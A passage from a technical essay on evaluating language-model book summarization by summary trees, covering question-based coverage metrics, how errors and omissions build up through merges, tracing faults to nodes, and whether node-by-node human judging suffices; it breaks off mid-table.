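For papers and reports, the values appear to compare rankings of the 12 summarizing systems rather than of individual summaries, because nearly all of them are multiples of 1/33, as they would be for 66 pairs of systems. If so, a τ of 0.52 means the ranking based on the questions matches the raters' ranking on 50 of the 66 pairs. QuestEval's −0.36 means its ranking matches theirs on only 21, which is worse than guessing.

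These results are encouraging for the newer method, but they don't show that it would work on novels. For the papers and reports, the raters judged whether each sentence of a summary was relevant, not whether the summary left out anything important. Nguyen and colleagues report that the longest documents have about 27,000 words, but they probably counted characters, because they also report an average of 105 words for a set of news summaries that are normally one sentence long. The longest documents would then have fewer than 5,000 words.

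It is also uncertain whether questions work better than asking a model for a rating. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic measures and found that no conventional one was reliable across subjects and lengths. On the same set of patents, its model-based coverage rating had a τ of 1.0, compared with 0.74 for the questions.

*BookAsSumQA* uses 30 books from BookSum. GPT-4o-mini extracts relationships between characters, events and ideas from each book and writes questions about the relationships it rates as important. The test covers 14 genres, such as romance and mystery, with a separate summary and five questions for each genre. Across all the books, GPT-4o-mini's merged summaries averaged 22.5 on ROUGE-1 and its updated summaries averaged 21.9. The score for merged summaries fell from 25.7 for books under 20,000 words to 20.5 for those over 200,000.

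Scores should decline somewhat when a 300-token summary has to represent ten times as much text. The 0.6-point difference between merging and updating is too small to mean much without a floor or a measure of uncertainty. The researchers did not compare the scores with human judgments, and they acknowledge that the answering model may have used outside knowledge, a particular risk with public-domain books.

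### Choosing questions that measure coverage

Questions about a book are a poor test of a summary's faithfulness, because a false statement in the summary lowers the score only if a question happens to concern it. Generating questions from the summary and answering them from the source avoids this problem, but the results are uneven. For Nguyen and colleagues' larger model, agreement with human ratings of faithfulness on government reports ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, depending on how they compared the answers.

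Checking a summary's claims is more direct than answering questions from it, but still far from perfect. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic scores with readers' verdicts in FABLES. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of −0.20 with those verdicts. The best method checked each fact against a scene from the book and a record of how the characters are related. Its correlation was 0.47, and 0.25 without that record. The paper did not test a question-based measure.

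Themes and readability are also difficult to test this way. A four-word answer can rarely describe a resentment that builds through many small signs. Longer answers can, but they need more careful marking. *Reading Between the Chapters*, for example, gives 20 of 100 marks for stating the connection that a question asks about, such as how a later event resolves an earlier one. Readability does not affect the score if the answering model can find facts in a disjointed list.

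To measure coverage, the questions should be ones a good summary ought to answer. Before seeing any summaries, people who have read the book could list what a summary of a given length should contain, and experimenters could keep the items that at least two readers list. Automatic selection has its own biases. For example, *BookAsSumQA* adds to a relationship's importance each time it recurs, which favors a long friendship over a murder that happens once.

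The questions should also come from every part of the book. Wu and colleagues' labelers reported that the models concentrated on earlier material, and questions drawn mainly from the opening chapters would reward this. Reporting results separately by question type also helps. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, the system failed most often on questions that depended on two specific scenes and least often on those it answered from book-level summaries alone. A set of mostly broad questions could therefore hide the loss of connections between scenes.

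A single book needs many questions to give a precise score. If a summary yields correct answers to 15 of 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 68%, even if the questions are an independent sample of everything the summary should cover. Comparing two kinds of tree requires using the same questions for both and averaging over many books.

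## Finding where information is lost and errors build up

A wrong answer can show that a summary is faulty, but not which node of the tree caused the fault. A node may have dropped a detail that matters later, or written something false that the nodes above it repeated. The book may also convey something that no single passage contains.

### Dropped details, false statements and scattered meanings

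Suppose a gardener in a mystery mentions in chapter 2 that he is left-handed, and in chapter 30 the detective shows that the killer was left-handed. A leaf summary of at most 128 tokens will probably leave out the gardener's remark, and a labeler who sees only that passage will approve the summary. The final summary can still name the killer, because chapter 30 does, but it can't explain how the detective found him.

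In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that Wu and colleagues discuss, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but that text was not in the leaf's input, and the model wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". An error like this may be more likely to persist than the correct statement, because summaries higher in the tree can reasonably omit a dance but not a marriage proposal. The error can also spread to later leaves, which receive earlier summaries as context and may then describe the dancing partner as a fiancé.

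In Wu and colleagues' example of slowly growing resentment, the evidence is spread across the book. Suppose a husband interrupts his wife in chapter 3, forgets her birthday in chapter 9 and sells her piano in chapter 20. One sentence in a node's summary could preserve the gardener's remark, but preserving the resentment requires summaries at several nodes to include small incidents and a summary at a higher node to connect them to the wife's resentment. Otherwise, the final summary may report a divorce without explaining why it happened.

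Better instructions can sometimes save a detail that looks unimportant. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each model returns only the second-smallest number in its part of the list, the final answer may be wrong. A planning model changed the instruction so that each model returned its two smallest numbers. This works because the planner can determine in advance what the last step will need. For a mystery, the equivalent instruction would be to keep any detail that might later identify the killer, and that could include almost every detail.

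### The arithmetic of a summary tree

An average book in Wu and colleagues' experiment had about 200 leaves of 600 tokens, or 120,000 tokens. The final summary had at most 384 tokens, a ratio of more than 300 to 1. The table shows how much of this compression happens at each of the four levels if every summary reaches its length limit.

| Step | Average input to one node (tokens) | Summary limit (tokens) | Compression |
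|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 600 | 128 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Height 1 | 1,280 | 192 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Height 2 | 1,280 | 384 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Root | 1,152 | 384 | 3 to 1 |

If a fact has a 0.9 probability of surviving each of the four steps, it reaches the final summary with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. At 0.95 per step, the probability is 0.81. Of 20 facts that belong in the summary, about 13 would reach it in the first case and 16 in the second. For 18 to reach it, each step would have to keep 97.4% of the facts it receives.

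Such high rates are possible only for a small selection of facts. The leaf summaries of one book contain up to 25,600 tokens, 67 times as many as the final summary. If every detail took up the same space, the average detail would have only about a 0.25 probability of surviving each of the three merges. Because most details have to be dropped, the quality of the final summary depends on whether the tree keeps the right ones.

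The same kind of calculation shows how false statements could become more common with each merge. Suppose 2% of the statements in the leaf summaries are false, and each merge is twice as likely to keep a false statement as a true one because false statements are more dramatic. After three merges, about 14% of the remaining statements would be false, even if no merge added an error.

Multiplying 0.9 by itself is correct if the steps are independent and every fact has the same chance of surviving each one. In practice, some facts are much more likely to survive than others. If half of the facts always survive and the other half have a 0.8 chance at each step, the average at the first step is still 0.9, but 70% of the facts reach the root instead of 66%.

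Repetition also helps. Suppose a fact appears in two parts of the book whose branches meet only at the root. Each copy reaches the root's input with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, so at least one arrives with probability 0.93. The root then keeps the fact with probability 0.9, which gives 0.83 overall. The benefit is smaller if the model tends to drop the fact wherever it appears.

Merging can also correct a mistake. If one leaf summary describes a visitor as Anna's sister and the next three describe her as Anna's mother, the merging step can resolve the conflict in favor of the majority. But if the first mistake reached the other leaves through their previous context, all four summaries may contain the same error.

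Xu and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by multiplying ratios of scores. They consider a system in which one model merges the partial answers of several others, and they define fidelity as the system's score divided by the ideal score:

fidelity = task fidelity × merging fidelity × model fidelity

Each factor compares two scores. With invented numbers, suppose the ideal score is 1.00.

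| Partial answers | Merging model | Score | Ratio to the score above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ideal answer to the whole task) | None | 1.00 | |
| Best possible | Best possible | 0.80 | Task fidelity: 0.80 |
| Best possible | Actual | 0.72 | Merging fidelity: 0.90 |
| Actual | Actual | 0.54 | Model fidelity: 0.75 |

The product is 0.54 by definition, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Task fidelity reflects how much information can't be recovered once the book is divided into parts. If it is 0.80, better models at the nodes can't raise the score above 0.80. Experimenters can't measure task fidelity exactly for a novel, because nobody has perfect chapter summaries or a perfect merging model. They could estimate model fidelity by merging careful human summaries of the passages and comparing the result with the usual merged summary.

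### Measured errors

Wu and colleagues attributed the gap between whole-book and single-node ratings to accumulating errors, but the ratings don't show how fast errors accumulate. Raters didn't lower a node's score for accurately repeating a false statement from its input.

Wu and colleagues listed the labelers' complaints roughly in order of frequency and severity, and confusion between characters came first. The models attributed actions to the wrong people and got relationships wrong. Sometimes they gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the author. Misread pronouns and long dialogues made this worse, and Wu and colleagues thought joining summaries together probably did too.

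The next complaint was that summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of *A Promised Land* never mentioned Obama's presidency, perhaps because he takes it for granted in many passages without stating it. Labelers also reported trouble with flashbacks and scene changes, and occasional quotations that misrepresented a character, such as one who was pretending to be someone else.

Repeated rewriting can distort a text even when nothing has to be left out. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly tested chains of translations, which are supposed to keep everything, with each output becoming the next input. Information became distorted over successive rounds, although less random output and stricter instructions reduced the damage. A summary tree has far fewer steps than a long translation chain, but each step also requires choosing what to discard.

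In Chang and colleagues' annotations, proofreaders marked about 12.7 points of confusion per 100 sentences in summaries made by merging and 21.9 in those made by updating a running summary, across all eight error types. Omissions of people, events or causes made up 57% of the confusion in merged summaries and 65% in updated ones. These counts include only omissions that someone can notice without having read the book.

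The survival calculation fits running summaries badly. These summaries used passages of 4,096 tokens, so a fact from the beginning of an average book had to survive 46 updates. If its chance of surviving each update were 0.9, its chance of reaching the final summary would be less than 1%. But people usually found the running summaries more detailed than the merged ones, so the true rate must be much higher. Most updates probably copy the existing text with few changes, and facts are mainly at risk when the summary grows too long and the model has to compress it. The number of steps therefore doesn't reliably predict how much information a method loses.

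Every leaf in a tree is usually the same number of steps from the root, so by this calculation all parts of a book should also be treated equally. But Wu and colleagues' labelers found too much emphasis on earlier material, and readers in FABLES found too much on the endings. Both studies used merging, so the tree's shape alone can't explain either result.

### Passage size and book length

Larger passages give each leaf more context and require fewer merges, but the model must understand more text at once. In August 2026, *LongNovel* still described the relationship between text length and false statements as largely unexplored.

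Kim and colleagues' results for FABLES allow a rough comparison of passage sizes. GPT-4 worked with passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 60 leaves for an average book, and readers marked 78.2% of its claims faithful. GPT-4 Turbo worked with passages of 100,000 tokens, or two leaves, and scored 77.6%. This small difference is only weak evidence against a large effect of passage size, because the models differ and either one might have done better with the other's passage size. Among the three models that used 2,048-token passages, the share of faithful claims ranged from 68.7% to 78.2%, so the choice of model can easily hide an effect of passage size.

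Even without this problem, the uncertainty would be about 5 points in either direction, given the numbers of claims. A proper test would run one model on the same books with several passage sizes. Chang and colleagues did this with Claude 2 and found that passage size had almost no effect on merged summaries, but they measured only coherence.

*BookAsSumQA* compared books of different lengths but did not vary passage size. The table shows how well questions could be answered from GPT-4o-mini's summaries, measured by ROUGE-1. In the retrieval method, the model summarized only passages that a search program had selected.

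| Length of book | Number of books | Merging | Running summary | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 words | 9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
| 90,000–110,000 words | 9 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| Over 200,000 words | 12 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Merging scored 5.2 points lower on the longest books than on the shortest, while retrieval scored 1.5 points lower. Some of merging's decline may come from the additional summarizing that longer books require, since harder questions alone should have lowered both scores by about the same amount. However, the groups contain different books, and retrieval's score on the shortest books may already have been so close to the score for an empty summary that it could not fall much further.

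Experiments that vary piece size also have to control for summary length. Kim and Kim found that their compressing agent shortened text less when it received smaller pieces, so changing the piece size also changes how much the summary can hold.

### How much better merging helps

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* gives the clearest evidence that a different merging method can reduce errors. Ou and Lapata ran tests on 194 novels published after 2022, keeping the passages at 8,000 tokens and changing only the input to each merge. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. PRISMA splits a summary into facts and compares them with those in a professional plot summary, while AlignScore compares the summary with the book itself.

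| Input to each merge | PRISMA | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and sentences picked by a trained model | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Summaries and passages found by search | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Summaries and passages the summarizer cited | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Picked sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Passages found by search only | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cited passages only | 21.8 | 78.4 |

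Adding sentences from the book raised the PRISMA score by 3.4 points, and by 1.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the summaries with source text nearly halved the score. But cited passages alone were the best input by AlignScore, which measures agreement with the book. Summaries made from passages alone can stay close to the book's text but, as Ou and Lapata noticed, dwell on casual dialogue or descriptions. Choosing a method only by its agreement with the book would therefore have led to one of the worst methods for coverage.

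They also checked individual claims about one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*. The share of correct claims rose from 59.1% with ordinary merging to 72.7% with added sentences. These percentages correspond to 13 and 16 correct claims out of 22, so the improvement may amount to three claims.

A larger input to each merge helped when the merges used source passages alone. Expanding the input from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the 8-billion-parameter model's PRISMA score from 23.3 to 27.9. The larger input gave the model more text from the same parts of the book but did not make the tree shallower. The score was still well below the 38.4 that the model reached at 8,000 tokens with both summaries and passages found by search.

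An extra step doesn't always reduce a measured score. Kim and Kim's system scored 62.1 on BERTScore for film scripts without its compressing agent and 65.7 with it. The compressed summaries may have scored higher simply because they were closer to the length of the references. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that longer summaries tend to get lower BERTScores.

### Tracing a fault through the tree

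A summary tree keeps every intermediate summary, so an experimenter can find out where a particular fault began. For a false claim, the search starts at the root:

1. Split the claim into its parts, because only one of them may be false.
2. Check whether the root's input, taken together, supports the false part. If it doesn't, the root introduced the error.
3. If it does, find the summaries that support the false part and check their inputs in the same way. Include the previous context, since an error may have come from a neighboring node.
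4. Continue down until a node's output makes the claim but its input doesn't support it. This is the node that introduced the error.

To find where a fact was lost, the experimenter starts with the passage that contains it, checks that passage's leaf summary, and follows the branch upward to the first summary that leaves the fact out. If the fact occurs in several passages, each one needs its own search.

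Both searches can be applied to the invented lighthouse novel. Its summary wrongly states that Tom burned the letters and leaves out that Crane let Edith's father drown.

| Level | The letters | The father's death |
|---|---|---|
| Book | Tom's wife puts the letters in the stove | Crane watches the boat sink and rows away |
| Leaf | Tom's wife burns the letters | Crane sees the boat sink and leaves |
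| Height 1 | Tom's family burns the letters | The father drowns at sea |
| Height 2 | Tom burns the letters | The father drowns |
| Root | Tom burns the letters | The father drowns |

The node at height 2 introduced the false statement about Tom. But the vague phrase "Tom's family" at height 1 made the mistake possible, so correcting only the higher node might not prevent similar errors. The node at height 1 also left out Crane's part in the death.

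Following one branch through the whole tree means reading the inputs to one node at each level. Not counting the previous context, these total about 4,300 tokens, less than 4% of an average book. The search is longer if a claim draws on several branches. Wu and colleagues describe tracing as a way to check "a relatively isolated fact", but a statement about the theme of a novel is not an isolated fact.

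Metropolitansky and Larson's checker, VeriTrail, automates the search for false claims. It finds the last level at which the evidence fully supported the claim before the final negative verdict, and reports the nodes that supplied that evidence as the likely source of the error. In the lighthouse example, the summaries at height 2 support the claim about Tom and those at height 1 do not, so it should point to height 2. If no level supports the claim, it attributes the error to the final summary. It can't locate an error when all the other verdicts were inconclusive.

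Metropolitansky and Larson warn against comparing a claim with one intermediate summary at a time. One summary may state that Edith's father hid Crane, and another that Edith reported Crane to the police. Only the two summaries together support the claim that Edith reported the man her father was hiding.

The summarizer can also record its sources as it writes. *TreeReader* (2025), a tool for reading academic papers, builds summaries from subsection summaries and attaches a reference to each key point. Readers can hover over a point to see the original text. Such references also need checking, because Ou and Lapata found that their models had difficulty producing accurate citations.

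To find out why the leaf made the *Pride and Prejudice* error, the experimenter could run it again with the whole chapter. If the model then describes an invitation to dance, the cause was missing context. If it still describes a marriage proposal, the model misread the scene. Output can vary, so each version needs several runs.

To find out why a fact was dropped, the experimenter can first raise the length limit. If the fact returns, the node was probably short of space. If it returns only when the instructions include a question about it, the model could find the fact but did not treat it as important. Wu and colleagues' question-specific trees produced answers to many more questions than general summaries did, which suggests that this second cause is common.

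A meaning scattered across the book needs a different test, because no leaf contains all of it. A reader can list the incidents that show the husband's behavior, and the experimenter can check how many appear in the leaf summaries. If most are missing, the model lost the evidence when it summarized the leaves. If most are present but the final summary doesn't mention the resentment, the experimenter can give the model the incidents in one short list. If the model recognizes the resentment from the list, it may have missed it in the tree because the incidents never reached the same node.

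## Judging each step or judging the whole summary

To trace a fault through the tree, someone must first notice that the final summary is wrong. The labelers who supervised training in 2021 could not have noticed this, because each compared one node's summary with that node's input. If they did this perfectly and approved every summary in a tree, would the final summary necessarily be a good summary of the book?

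If judging each step is enough to ensure a good summary, people could supervise work of any length by checking small steps. If it isn't, more careful labelers would not solve the problem. Whether it is enough depends on the criterion. Wu and colleagues did not analyze their criteria one at a time, so the reasoning below is an argument and not a finding from their study.

### Which qualities carry up the tree

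The final summary is faithful to the book if every statement in each node's output follows from that node's input, and if everyone reads that input in the sense it has in the book. If a passage supports a leaf summary, and the leaf summary supports a statement higher up, then the passage supports that statement too, however many levels there are.

The second condition fails when a summary leaves out the context that determined what its words meant. In an invented novel, Anna Hale hides a deserter in her barn, and her mother-in-law, also called Mrs. Hale, reports him.

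| Node | Relevant input | Summary | Judged from the input | Judged from the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | The mother-in-law, called only "Mrs. Hale" in this scene, talks to the police | Mrs. Hale tells the police where the deserter is | Faithful | Faithful |
| Height 1 | Anna Hale hides a deserter. Mrs. Hale tells the police where the deserter is | Anna Hale hides a deserter, then reports him | Faithful | False |
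| Root | Anna Hale hides a deserter, then reports him | Anna betrays the man she is hiding | Faithful | False |

The mistake occurs at the middle node, but a labeler judging that step has no reason to suspect that two women are called Mrs. Hale. A very strict labeler could object that the input never identifies Mrs. Hale as Anna. But merging summaries constantly requires deciding that two descriptions refer to the same person, so labelers who rejected every such inference would reject many correct summaries. In the misread dance invitation from *Pride and Prejudice*, the context was already missing at the leaf.

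Good coverage at each step doesn't guarantee good coverage of the whole book, even when everyone reads every input correctly. A labeler can judge what matters most in a node's input, but that may not be what matters most in the book.

Another invented novel is about a country doctor who hides his growing deafness for thirty years. A separate node summarizes each of its 20 sections, with room for three events. Every section contains three dramatic events of its own, such as a flood, a wedding or a murder trial, and a short scene in which the doctor mishears someone. That scene is only the fourth most important event in its section, so all 20 nodes leave it out, and a careful labeler approves all 20 summaries. The nodes above receive 60 events and no mention of deafness. The final summary is an accurate history of a country town, but it omits the doctor's deafness, which is what the novel is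 about.

Judging each node by its own input can even discourage the right choice. Mentioning the misheard remark instead of the wedding would make the summary of the whole book better, but the labeler would mark it down.

Coherence is simpler to judge, because people can assess the final summary without the book or the tree. When Chang and colleagues had people check reported points of confusion, one test was whether the summary answered the annotator's question anywhere, even implicitly. They paid $1.70 per summary and $0.15 per reported point, for a total of $418.85 for 100 summaries. Someone who has read the book may be a worse judge of coherence, because they can fill gaps from memory. However, the annotator's question also had to matter for understanding the main storyline, which someone with only the summary has to guess.

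A reader who doesn't know the book can only partly judge the fourth criterion, abstraction. They can see whether a summary describes larger developments or lists events, but not whether those developments are the right ones.

### What the 2021 results show

Wu and colleagues told labelers to treat the summaries in a node's input as true, so a labeler who suspected a mistake in one still had to accept an output that repeated it. Readers' ratings of whole-book summaries were lower than the ratings for any type of node, so high ratings at the nodes did not guarantee a high rating for the book. But the node summaries also had faults, so the gap doesn't show how much of the problem came from mistakes that labelers could see and how much from losses that they could not.

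Node ratings were more useful for comparing models. Wu and colleagues knew from these ratings that their last full-tree model was worse than the previous one, and the whole-book ratings then showed the same decline. The sampling temperatures that worked best on leaves also worked best on whole books. People who see only single nodes may therefore be able to tell which of two models is better, even if they can't tell whether either is good. Two cases are little evidence, though, and the last model was worse at every height, which made the comparison easy.

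In another comparison, the best full-tree model did better than the best first-subtree model at higher nodes and worse at lower ones, while their whole-book summaries were about equally good. The method has no rule for weighing a better merge against a worse leaf, so the node ratings don't show which model is better overall.

The first-subtree model had trained only on leaves and the first merge above them, so its success suggests that a model can apply what it learns there to higher merges. It doesn't show that labelers' judgments of the higher merges are useless, because full-tree training had other problems. Wu and colleagues had tuned the settings of their largest models very little because tuning took so much computing power. They suspected that the reinforcement learning was at fault, since neither the reward model nor the model trained on human examples had become significantly worse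 on lower nodes. They could not rule out a bug or chance differences between runs.

Labelers agreed less about a merge when they found its input less coherent, so the reliability of a judgment at one node partly depends on the nodes below it. Wu and colleagues give no figures for this, and a confusing book could have caused both the incoherent input and the disagreement. Labelers can also agree on an inaccurate summary. In the example of the two Mrs. Hales, the input to the root is clear but false, and labelers would probably all approve the result.

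No reward passed from one node to another, so a leaf summary that left out the doctor's deafness would not be penalized when readers rejected the final summary. Wu and colleagues did not test a version in which the final rating affected the lower nodes, so their results don't show whether that would have helped. They also left open whether each training exercise should cover more of the tree. Longer exercises would give the model more practice on its own summaries, but the same amount of computing would cover fewer trees. The reward model would also have to score summaries that were less like those it had trained on.

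### Judging each node against the book

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe an arrangement they found more appealing, in which the labeler would judge each node's summary against all the text it covers, with help from the lower summaries and, where necessary, the original text. The score at the root would then measure the quality of the whole book summary, not just the last merge, as it did in the experiment.

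They did not try this, and the reading could take far longer. The table assumes that an average book has 120,000 tokens and takes 12 hours to read, and that node inputs are the maximum length and are read at the same speed.

| Height | Book text covered by one node (tokens) | Time to read that text | Time to read the node's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 6,000 | 36 minutes | 8 minutes |
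| 2 | 40,000 | 4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 3 (root) | 120,000 | 12 hours | 7 minutes |

Labelers who consulted the text only when something seemed wrong would need less time than the third column shows. But nothing seems wrong in the summaries about the doctor, so they might never check those summaries against the text.

A defender of node-by-node judging can reply that it is the only kind in which the time per judgment doesn't grow with the length of the book. For a book ten times as long, reading the text under the root would take 120 hours, while reading the root's input would still take about seven minutes. Judging against the whole is also impossible when a task is too large for anyone to take in.

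This reply is convincing for coverage, because checking that nothing important is missing requires considering everything that could have been included. It is weaker for faithfulness, because people could check a sample of the final summary's factual statements against the book, and finding the source of a single fact takes little reading even in a much longer book.

### Comparing tree-only judges with readers

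A more direct test than comparing the 2021 ratings would have two groups judge the same final summaries. One group would see only the summary tree, and the other would have read the book. Both would mark statements as true or false, list important omissions, point out confusing sentences and choose between pairs of summaries.

The tree-only group should include people who see one node each, as in 2021, and people who can browse all the summaries. Someone browsing might find a leaf that mentions Anna's mother-in-law and realize there are two Mrs. Hales.

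Each book also needs two readers, because tree-only judges can't be expected to agree with a reader more often than another reader does. Kim and colleagues had two readers for only two of their books. As with the automatic claim checkers, overall agreement would favor a judge who approved everything, so it would be more informative to report the share of errors and omissions identified by readers that the tree-only judges also found.

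If the argument about the criteria is right, tree-only judges should judge coherence about as well as readers do, but miss some false statements and many omissions. If they found omissions as often as readers did, it would mean that either novels like the one about the doctor are rare or the trees preserve more clues than the argument assumes.

Testing whether approval at every node is enough would take a lot of labeler time. Based on Wu and colleagues' timings for comparisons, checking 200 leaves at 4 minutes each and 24 higher nodes at 10 to 15 minutes each would take 17 to 19 hours. Reading a book and checking one summary of it in detail takes about 14 hours. The same reader can then judge further summaries in about two hours each, while every new summary has its own tree to check. Experimenters could check a few trees completely and, in the others, check only the nodes behind selected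 statements. They should select some statements that readers accepted and some that readers rejected, so that labelers can't assume that something is wrong.

The same people could judge a summary from its tree, read the book and then judge the summary again. This would prevent differences in strictness between judges from affecting the comparison, although the first verdict might influence the second.

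The research organization Ought (2020) ran a related test with short texts. Participants evaluated arguments for claims about movie reviews, each seeing only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. When participants judged a claim without any supporting steps, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better when they judged the steps, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible by itself. The analysis was exploratory and concerned only whether claims were true, so it has no bearing on omissions.

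*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* compares several ways of having models score full-length novels. The models scored 150 recent novels, and the researchers compared the scores with average reader ratings on Goodreads. The table gives the agreement as Kendall's τ.

| How the model judged the novel | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once (shorter novels only) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
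| Chapter by chapter, averaging the scores | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| With one assessment, updated after each chapter | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| From a summary and excerpts | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Averaging chapter scores worked better than judging the whole novel at once, but a τ of 0.15 means that the model and the readers agreed on the order of only about 58% of pairs of novels. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at judging a complete text. The whole-novel test also used only books that fitted into 128,000 tokens. The result doesn't transfer directly to summaries, because a novel with good chapters is probably good, but good chapter summaries can still lead to a final summary that omits the point.

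### Rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes

A model training on a task with several steps can receive feedback on each step, which is called process supervision, or only on the complete attempt, which is called outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains the usual argument for process supervision: it can locate a mistake and penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

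In most of this work, feedback on steps costs more than feedback on outcomes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that step feedback works substantially better, citing studies from 2022 and 2024, but that its high cost has led researchers to automate it. With books, step feedback is cheaper because a labeler can judge one node in minutes but needs hours of reading to judge the outcome. Results from other tasks may also not carry over to books. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) found that step feedback helped models that search for information handle new kinds of questions, but that reward signals behaved quite differently in this task than in mathematics.

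*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of feedback for summarization. One model reads a scientific paper 500 tokens at a time and updates a running summary of at most 500 tokens. A second model then answers five multiple-choice questions using only the final summary. It gets 1 point for a correct answer, loses a third of a point for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer, so guessing averages zero.

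The step reward has two parts. The first is higher when the summary makes the correct answers easier to predict. The second is higher when the previous summary and the new piece of text make the new summary more probable. The second part resembles a labeler's check of faithfulness at one node. The first is closer to coverage, but it depends on answers that the summarizer never sees. The table shows average scores on 338 papers, as percentages of the maximum.

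| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None, only written instructions | 31.3 |
| Imitating the updates with the highest immediate step reward | 29.1 |
| Step rewards only | 50.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 54.4 |
| Both, with step rewards kept throughout | 57.1 |
| Both, with step rewards phased out midway | 66.4 |

Combining step rewards with the outcome reward worked best, but most of the advantage depended on phasing out the step rewards at the right time. When they stayed until the end, the score was less than 3 points higher than with the outcome reward alone.

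In the runs with step rewards, each update was also credited with the rewards of later updates. Wu and colleagues didn't credit their nodes this way. The closest equivalent to their method in the table is imitating the updates with the best immediate reward, which scored slightly below written instructions alone. Jeong and colleagues conclude that a model choosing one step at a time can't plan what to keep for later. But the imitation version used supervised training while the others used reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the difference.

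Summaries from the model trained only with step rewards contained an average of 63 claims that the paper supported, compared with 54 for the best combination. But when GPT-4.1 compared each kind with summaries from the untrained model, it rated the step-reward summaries more useful in only 47% of cases, against 73% for the combination. In every version trained with reinforcement learning, the papers supported about 98% of the summary's claims. This fits the argument that feedback on steps is better at keeping summaries faithful than at selecting what matters.

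A second test on conversations showed that an outcome reward also has a weakness. The model kept a running record of a user's goals and preferences for an assistant to use. With only an outcome reward, the final records scored 8.8 out of 10 for accuracy, close to the 9.0 that the combination reached. Yet GPT-4.1's estimates of user satisfaction were lower for an assistant that used these records than for one that had none. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to errors in the earlier records, which misled the assistant during the conversation. Similarly, a good final summary doesn't guarantee that the lower summaries in its tree are correct, which is a problem if people use them to check the final one.

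The papers in these tests had at most 12,500 tokens, about a tenth of a novel, and no humans judged the summaries. The step rewards also required the correct answers during training. For a novel, someone would have to decide in advance which questions a good summary should let a reader answer, and would probably have to read the book to do so.

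## Comparing decomposed reading with reading the whole book at once

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions about a novel correctly from a summary tree. If the same model scores 80% with the full text, splitting the book cost it 20 points. If it scores 40% with the full text, perhaps because it loses track in long inputs, splitting the book gained it 20. And if it scores 55% without the book, the tree contributed very little. A score for decomposition needs other runs beside it, and five conditions cover the main possibilities:

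- Whole book: the model receives the complete text and the question in one input.
- Retrieval: a search program picks passages that resemble the question, and the model answers from those.
- Agentic search: the model writes its own search queries, reads the results and searches again until it is ready to answer.
- Summary tree: the model answers from summaries of the book.
- No book: the model receives only the question and the title.

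The same conditions work for summaries. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* used a version of the last condition, in which models wrote a detailed plot summary from the title and author alone. In its whole-book version, models received the text but not the title or author.

### What has to be equal

Every condition should use the same books, questions and model, including the model that writes the summaries. The rules for answering should also match, because if only one prompt lets the model decline to answer, the other condition gains some points from guessing. Overlap scores such as ROUGE-L also penalize whichever condition produces longer answers.

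The amount of text the model reads is harder to equalize, because a tree requires a lot of reading before the first question and very little afterwards. The table assumes a 120,000-token book and a tree like Wu and colleagues', where earlier summaries fill the remaining space in each input. The model answers from the summaries just below the root. Retrieval supplies 30,000 tokens per question.

| Condition | Tokens read for 1 question | Tokens read for 30 questions |
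|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 120,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Retrieval | 30,000 | 900,000 |
| Summary tree | 428,000 | 462,000 |

The tree is the most expensive method for one question. It becomes cheaper than whole-book reading at the fourth question and cheaper than retrieval at the fifteenth, and it is the cheapest method for thirty. This comparison leaves out the cost of the model's output and of preparing the text for search. Whole-book reading costs less if the provider stores the processed book between questions.

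### ReadAgent, RAPTOR and retrieval in the book's order

*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared two systems that condense a text in stages with simpler retrieval at several budgets.

ReadAgent has a model divide the text into pages at natural breaks and condense each page into a short gist. Given a question, the model reads the gists, chooses up to six pages to reread in full, and then answers.

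RAPTOR builds a summary tree, but it groups passages by content instead of position. A program splits the text into short pieces and clusters related ones, a model summarizes each cluster, and the process repeats on the summaries up to the top of the tree. For each question, a search program picks the best matches from all levels, so the model may receive both original text and summaries. In principle, this could help with meaning that is scattered across a book. For example, three small scenes from a failing marriage might end up in one cluster.

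Simple retrieval uses pieces of up to 100 tokens. It adds the pieces most similar to the question, best match first, until it reaches the budget. Ordered retrieval, which Laitenberger and colleagues call DOS RAG, selects pieces the same way but then puts them back in their original order.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 229 multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench, a set of tests on long documents. The documents averaged 184,000 tokens.

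| Tokens supplied per question | Simple retrieval | Ordered retrieval | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
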